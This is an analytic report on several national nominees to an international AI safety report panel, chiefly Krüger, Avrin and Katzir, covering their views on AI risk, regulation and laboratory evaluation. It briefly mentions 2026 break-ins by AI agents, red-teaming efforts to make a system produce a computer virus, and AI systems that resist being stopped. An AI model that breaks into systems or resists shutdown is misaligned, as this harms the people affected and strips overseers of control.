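The method works well where experts can write the rules down. It would be much harder to list everything that an agent with a web browser must not do. So the method looks more promising for the medical and industrial uses that Krüger often discusses than for the most general systems.

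In the January 2025 release, Krüger said the greatest danger he saw was faulty AI. He thought AI that doesn't work as intended could gradually influence society once it had become part of everyday life. Like Oliver, he expected damage that builds up slowly and is easy to miss. But Krüger blamed faults in the systems, while the loss of skills that worried Oliver could come from relying on AI that works perfectly.

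In 2025 the Bavarian news service BR24 asked Krüger whether AI was killing our future. According to Saarland University (2025), he said no and that AI has great potential to create economic value, including in Europe. That potential is a good reason to want AI, but it doesn't show that AI is safe.

### Krüger on pausing and regulation

On his DFKI profile page, Antonio Krüger calls the advance of AI "unstoppable" and says the challenge is to balance innovation with responsibility. The companies responsible for much of that advance could slow it if they trusted one another to do the same, so calls for a pause are not pointless, though they would be if "unstoppable" were literally true. In September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, called for slower development of powerful models across the industry, and other AI company heads agreed.

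The Science Media Center Germany collected nine researchers' reactions to the call. In *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026) favoured regulation and evaluation, and considered the risks real but hard to measure. Krüger was not one of the nine, and no comment from him on the 2026 break-ins by AI agents has been found.

Krüger and Oliver both want people to shape AI. Mukherjee, in *As AI reshapes our world, Krüger's vision is clear*, an article about a podcast interview, reports Krüger's view that AI should adapt to people and not the other way round. Krüger also says AI's advance is unstoppable, while Oliver wants citizens to reject the idea that technology follows a fixed course. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Krüger is talking about whether AI will keep advancing, and Oliver is more concerned with who decides what it is for. They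 differ more clearly over who should shape AI. Krüger puts most of his hopes in research and neutral auditors, and Oliver also wants ordinary citizens to mobilise.

Krüger supports European regulation with reservations. In August 2022 he told Visser (*Antonio Krüger*, 2022) that the EU's planned AI law could make Europe a pioneer, but that regulation must not stifle innovation. In the podcast he praised the resulting AI Act for regulating how people use AI instead of the technology itself, with closer scrutiny of riskier uses. His description leaves out the Act's duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which apply whatever people use the models for. Those duties matter because a developer can't foresee every use of such a model.

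He was less worried about jobs. According to Mukherjee, he expected AI to change jobs more than eliminate them, although he accepted that companies might need fewer workers for the same tasks. Both could be true if, as he hoped, labour shortages in ageing countries such as Germany offset the lower demand for workers.

By 2025 Krüger was putting more emphasis on investment. In January he said Germany and Europe should put more money into safety technology and not rely only on regulation to contain risks. In February 2026 he called for a German AI safety institute to monitor AI's development and continuously advise the federal government. He also called for more spending on AI research and infrastructure, in which he has an interest because DFKI could well benefit.

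Other organisations have also asked for an institute. In June 2026 the digital industry association Bitkom proposed one in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026). It pointed to the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and argued that the federal government lacked a detailed enough picture of what frontier models can do.

Krüger has promoted the Report in public, as panel members are supposed to, and called its January 2025 edition a good, comprehensive survey. His proposal for a safety institute is stronger evidence of his own opinion. He presented it as a way to act on what the Report indicates, but the Report doesn't endorse any particular policy.

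### Italy and Ukraine

A brief search in Italian found nothing on AI risk or AI law by Andrea Monti, a lawyer and Italy's nominee. The search was far too limited to conclude that he has said nothing on either subject.

Oleksii Molchanovskyi, Ukraine's nominee, is the director of innovation at the Ukrainian Catholic University. A short search in Ukrainian found no statement by him on regulation or on AI in wartime. He chairs an expert committee under the Ministry of Digital Transformation. The ministry's *AI Committee* lists subgroups on public administration, education, regulation, and defence and security. Tymofiy Mylovanov, the committee's co-chair and president of the Kyiv School of Economics, leads the regulation subgroup.

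Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation favours regulating AI from the bottom up. Under its roadmap, *Дорожня карта з регулювання штучного інтелекту в Україні*, companies first get tools to help them prepare, and a law follows later. The ministry wants to protect human rights and adopt EU standards while keeping Ukrainian businesses competitive. The delay gives companies time to adjust, but careless ones have less to fear in the meantime. Molchanovskyi may or may not agree with this sequence.

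The war with Russia interrupted the committee's policy work. *The War in Ukraine and AI Regulation*, an essay on the European Commission's Futurium website, describes how some members went to the front while others volunteered, worked for the authorities or advised the military on technologies including AI. It is unclear who wrote the essay, so it cannot be attributed to Molchanovskyi. One of its photographs shows Serhiy Yarmolenko, a lawyer who joined the committee in 2020, in uniform on the battlefield.

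## Government officials: France, Israel, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

Guillaume Avrin was France's nominee until at least July 2025. He is an engineer with a doctorate in robotics and neuroscience, and he tested AI systems as head of AI at the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), the national laboratory for measurement and testing. The French government (2023) then appointed him national coordinator for AI. His former department at LNE had a method for assessing learned software, at least for machines that do a single task, although Johnson, the British nominee, doubted that anyone could assess such software properly.

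### How a laboratory tests an AI system

In *Artificial intelligence evaluation*, Avrin wanted testers to follow the rules of metrology, the science of measurement. A test should give the same result when repeated, and its conditions should represent the system's real use. These aims conflict because real conditions never repeat exactly.

The ROSE Challenge, a French competition for weeding robots that ran from 2018 to 2021, shows how testers deal with this. Ministries wanted to reduce herbicide use, and four teams built robots to do the weeding instead. *Validation de méthodologies d'évaluation de solutions de désherbage autonomes* (Regnier, Avrin and colleagues, 2021) describes how LNE and the agricultural research institute INRAE tested the robots in a field in central France.

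"Weeding" is too vague to score, so the testers first defined it as clearing a strip 10 centimetres wide along a row of maize or beans without harming the crop. In one test, the robot only had to find the plants in photographs. In another, coloured plastic discs marked every plant, yellow for weeds and blue for crops, and the robot only had to destroy the weeds. A third test had no discs and covered the whole job. If a robot left weeds standing in the third test, the first two helped to show whether it had failed to detect them or failed to hit them.

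The organisers had four weed species sown at a fixed density and assigned the plots to teams at random. They could not control the weather, light or soil moisture, so they planned to measure these and account for them. This only partly worked. In 2020, pandemic restrictions pushed the tests from early summer to October, and the different weather made the results harder to interpret.

Each robot photographed the same rows and submitted its labels soon afterwards. To provide correct answers for comparison, human experts labelled a random sample of 250 of the images, outlining each plant and recording whether it was a weed or a crop. For a tenth of the images, two experts worked separately so that the organisers could compare their labels.

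For the photographs, the main measure was an error rate:

error rate = (confusions + false alarms + misses) ÷ plants in the experts' labels

A miss or a false alarm counts as one point, and a confusion, such as labelling a weed as maize, counts as two. Suppose the experts found ten plants. The robot missed one, mistook a stone for a weed and labelled another weed as maize. That makes four points, so its error rate is 40%. A robot that confused all ten plants would have an error rate of 200%.

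This formula penalises mistaking maize for a weed as much as mistaking a weed for maize, although a farmer would probably mind the first mistake more, since the robot would then destroy the crop. The organisers also reported results separately for weeds and crops, which helps.

The last step is to say how much to trust the number. In the field, two people counted the plants independently, and a third stepped in if their counts differed by more than 10%. This catches careless counting, but not errors due to chance in which plants were sampled. If experts checked 250 plants from different images and a robot had labelled 200 correctly, its success rate would be 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus five percentage points. As in the air traffic example, that margin would apply only to conditions like those of the test.

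Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro reported in a 2023 OECD chapter that the robots' success at weeding ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on crop growth and the weather. LNE also coordinated METRICS, a European project that extended this kind of competition to healthcare, factories and infrastructure inspection. METRICS evaluated more than 50 robots in the field, according to CORDIS, the EU's research results service.

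### Where the method runs out

The method treats the system as a black box, as Messina and colleagues explained. Testers feed in data and measure what comes out, whatever the technology inside. This lets them compare very different machines fairly, but a good score doesn't show why a machine succeeded or when it will fail.

It also needs a definable task. In an LNE campaign on cooking chatbots, which ran from 2020 to 2022, systems succeeded about 60% of the time when they had a specific task and less than 30% of the time in open conversation. Chatbots have improved enormously since then, so these figures are out of date, but it is still difficult to say what counts as success in an open conversation. An American campaign on detecting and tracking news topics ended after three rounds, partly because its organisers had never clearly defined the central concepts.

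For general-purpose AI, a laboratory would need a separate definition for each use.

At a hearing on AI and information that the city of Paris held on 28 May 2024, Avrin contrasted LNE's reproducible measurements with the British government's approach. He said that a British tester might spend five days trying to break a system and make it produce a computer virus. He found this approach interesting because it helps to establish the limits of what a system can do. Ville de Paris' *L'IA et l'information* (2025), the record of the hearing, has him calling it "rectiligne" (rectilinear), almost certainly a mishearing of "red teaming", the usual name for such attacks.

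Measurement estimates how often a system fails in ordinary use, while an attack shows whether a determined person can make it do something dangerous. For a weapon or a virus, one successful attack may be enough to matter, and an average over 250 cases could easily miss it.

### Avrin on existential risk

At the hearing, Avrin warned his audience to be careful with what he called the Anglo-Saxon analysis of existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival. In his view, its promoters exaggerated these risks to stop the spread of open-source models, which anyone can download and run, so that they could keep control of the technology and its profits.

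This argument about motives has some force, since a company that sells access to a closed model does gain if governments restrict free competitors. But a risk can be real even if somebody profits from talking about it, and many people who worry about this one, including Bengio, have no closed model to sell. The argument also applies to France, which had its own commercial reasons to prefer that people worry less. Avrin's job was to help French AI companies grow, and at the same hearing he praised Mistral, a French developer of language models.

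He thought that disinformation was already happening everywhere, while help with building chemical weapons was perhaps not generative AI's most immediate risk. He proposed tools that let the public recognise AI-generated content, watermarks (hidden signals that identify such content) and better evaluation of the most advanced models. He announced plans for a French centre of expertise to carry out the evaluations.

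His direst prediction was about France's economy rather than AI. He said France was living on credit because of its trade deficit, and that in fifty years there might be no France, or not one that people today would recognise, unless its companies became competitive again. He offered less evidence for this than he would have accepted from the people he was criticising. He wanted French companies to win the market for industrial AI, which he called a race against the clock.

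Avrin also criticized the Bletchley Park summit. He saw a good deal of politics and marketing in it, and complained that Britain had almost claimed to have invented AI evaluation when Europe had been working on it for years. He said LNE's AI evaluation department dated from 2008 and had tested 1,500 systems, and he ranked it probably second in the world. He was ranking his own department, which is a reason for some caution. He was on the Report's panel when he made these comments, in the month the interim version came out, but he did not mention the Report.

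### Avrin on regulation and human oversight

Avrin wanted good European rules but distrusted the reasoning behind some of them. He thought supporters of very strict rules in the EU's AI Act believed they were resisting American influence while relying on arguments imported from America. He also wanted France to organise a large international AI competition so that it could keep control of the measures and test procedures, and make them reflect French and European values. The weeding robots illustrate a reason for wanting this control beyond national pride, since whoever sets the penalties decides which mistakes count.

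His most useful remarks were about human oversight. Another speaker had said that war moves too fast for permanent human control. Avrin replied by describing an AI system that finds fractures or cancers in medical images. Even if the system is designed to require a radiologist's approval, he said, the European assessment treats it as if no human were involved, so it must perform well enough to work alone. He found this reassuring because he thought people would question an AI less as it improved.

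This is a sensible rule for a device that does one thing. The test is whether the patient would still be all right if the tired radiologist clicked "approve". The rule is harder to apply to an AI agent that takes on new tasks every day, since no fixed level of performance covers them all. It also addresses how well the system works but not whether anyone could stop it. Avrin did not discuss AI systems that resist being stopped, so his concern about oversight does not amount to a view on loss of control.

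### After Avrin

Avrin left his post coordinating French AI policy in June 2025, according to ActuIA's *Guillaume Avrin steps down as national AI coordinator and joins Arlequin AI*, although the UK government's panel list still gave his old title on 4 July. Arlequin AI is a Paris start-up that analyses the web and social networks for public and private decision-makers. Avrin worried about disinformation before he joined, but he now has a commercial interest in the subject.

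In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, the French deputy Antoine Valentin (2026) complained that nobody had steered the national AI strategy during the eight months before a new coordinator arrived in March 2026. Valentin does not name the new coordinator. If Jonathan Collas holds the French seat on the Report's panel, France filled that seat before it filled the coordinator's post.

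*Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), by the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, is the institutional document closest to Avrin's work. It presents a new national institute for AI evaluation and security as a way to create trust, and describes the institute as a first in Europe, although Britain set one up in 2023. It also calls for workers and unions to help shape AI regulation, so that the subject isn't left only to specialists in algorithms.

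### Ziv Katzir and Israel's AI programme

Ziv Katzir, the Israeli nominee, worked in the surveillance and security industry before joining the government. He spent about 15 years at the technology company Verint, ending as chief technology officer of its cyber intelligence division, which later became a separate company called Cognyte. He has a doctorate in AI, and the OECD's profile page, *Ziv Katzir*, lists him in its expert group on AI futures.

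He heads the AI programme of TELEM at the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency. TELEM is a voluntary forum in which public bodies pool money for research infrastructure that none of them would build alone. A supercomputer would be an obvious example, since a university, a start-up and the army might each need one for part of the year. TELEM's members include the defence ministry's research directorate, the finance ministry and the body that plans university budgets.

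Over two phases, the government has allocated about a fifth of the money the forum recommended. Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy* reports that the forum recommended spending 5.26 billion shekels, then about 1.4 billion dollars. The State Comptroller of Israel, the public auditor, put the first phase at about 550 million shekels for 2021 to 2023. The Israel Innovation Authority (2024) then announced 500 million shekels for a second phase lasting until 2027, covering research, training and the use of AI in government services.

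Katzir has spoken about AI risk in general terms. In ISRAEL21c's *AI is humanity's best hope and worst fear, says top AI policymaker*, he expected "huge benefits" from AI and added, "We might see terrible things as well." The article opens by calling an AI apocalypse unlikely, but that is the magazine's wording, not a quotation from him. His remark shows that he takes the risks seriously, but not which risks he means, since "terrible things" could cover anything from fraud to war.

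Katzir has been more specific about national capacity in Ynetnews' *AI is changing fast*, where he said Israel was trying to keep its position as an "AI powerhouse". He described the change from narrow AI, which does one task, to generative models that people can easily adapt to many. He said the "borders" of this new AI are not well defined and the science behind it is public. If the science is public, a country can't stay ahead for long by knowing things others don't, which is a reason to spend on computers and trained people. Public science also makes dangerous knowledge harder to contain, although Katzir was talking about leadership.

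In *Using AI for a better future*, Katzir also called innovation crucial to rebuilding after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and to creating better services for all Israelis.

A May 2025 paper by the Israel Innovation Authority (2025) sets out the programme's institutional position on regulation. It aims for rules that encourage "responsible innovation" and remain compatible with international standards. It also proposes regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. Sandboxes suit products whose failures are small and visible, but they would be less useful for a model that anyone can copy once it leaves the sandbox.

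In October 2025 the Israeli prime minister's office appointed Erez Askal, a reserve brigadier general, to run a new National AI Directorate. According to BABL AI's *Erez Askal Named to Lead Israel's New National AI Directorate* (2025), it will coordinate innovation, regulation, infrastructure and research. This overlaps with much of what Katzir's TELEM programme does.

### Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

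Only the posts of the other three officials are certain, and their views on AI risk can't be inferred from those. Fahad Albalawi, a senior adviser, and Noora AlMalek, an associate project manager, both work for state bodies that deal with AI. Ahmet Halit Hatip works in foreign relations, which may alone explain why Türkiye sent him to an international body.
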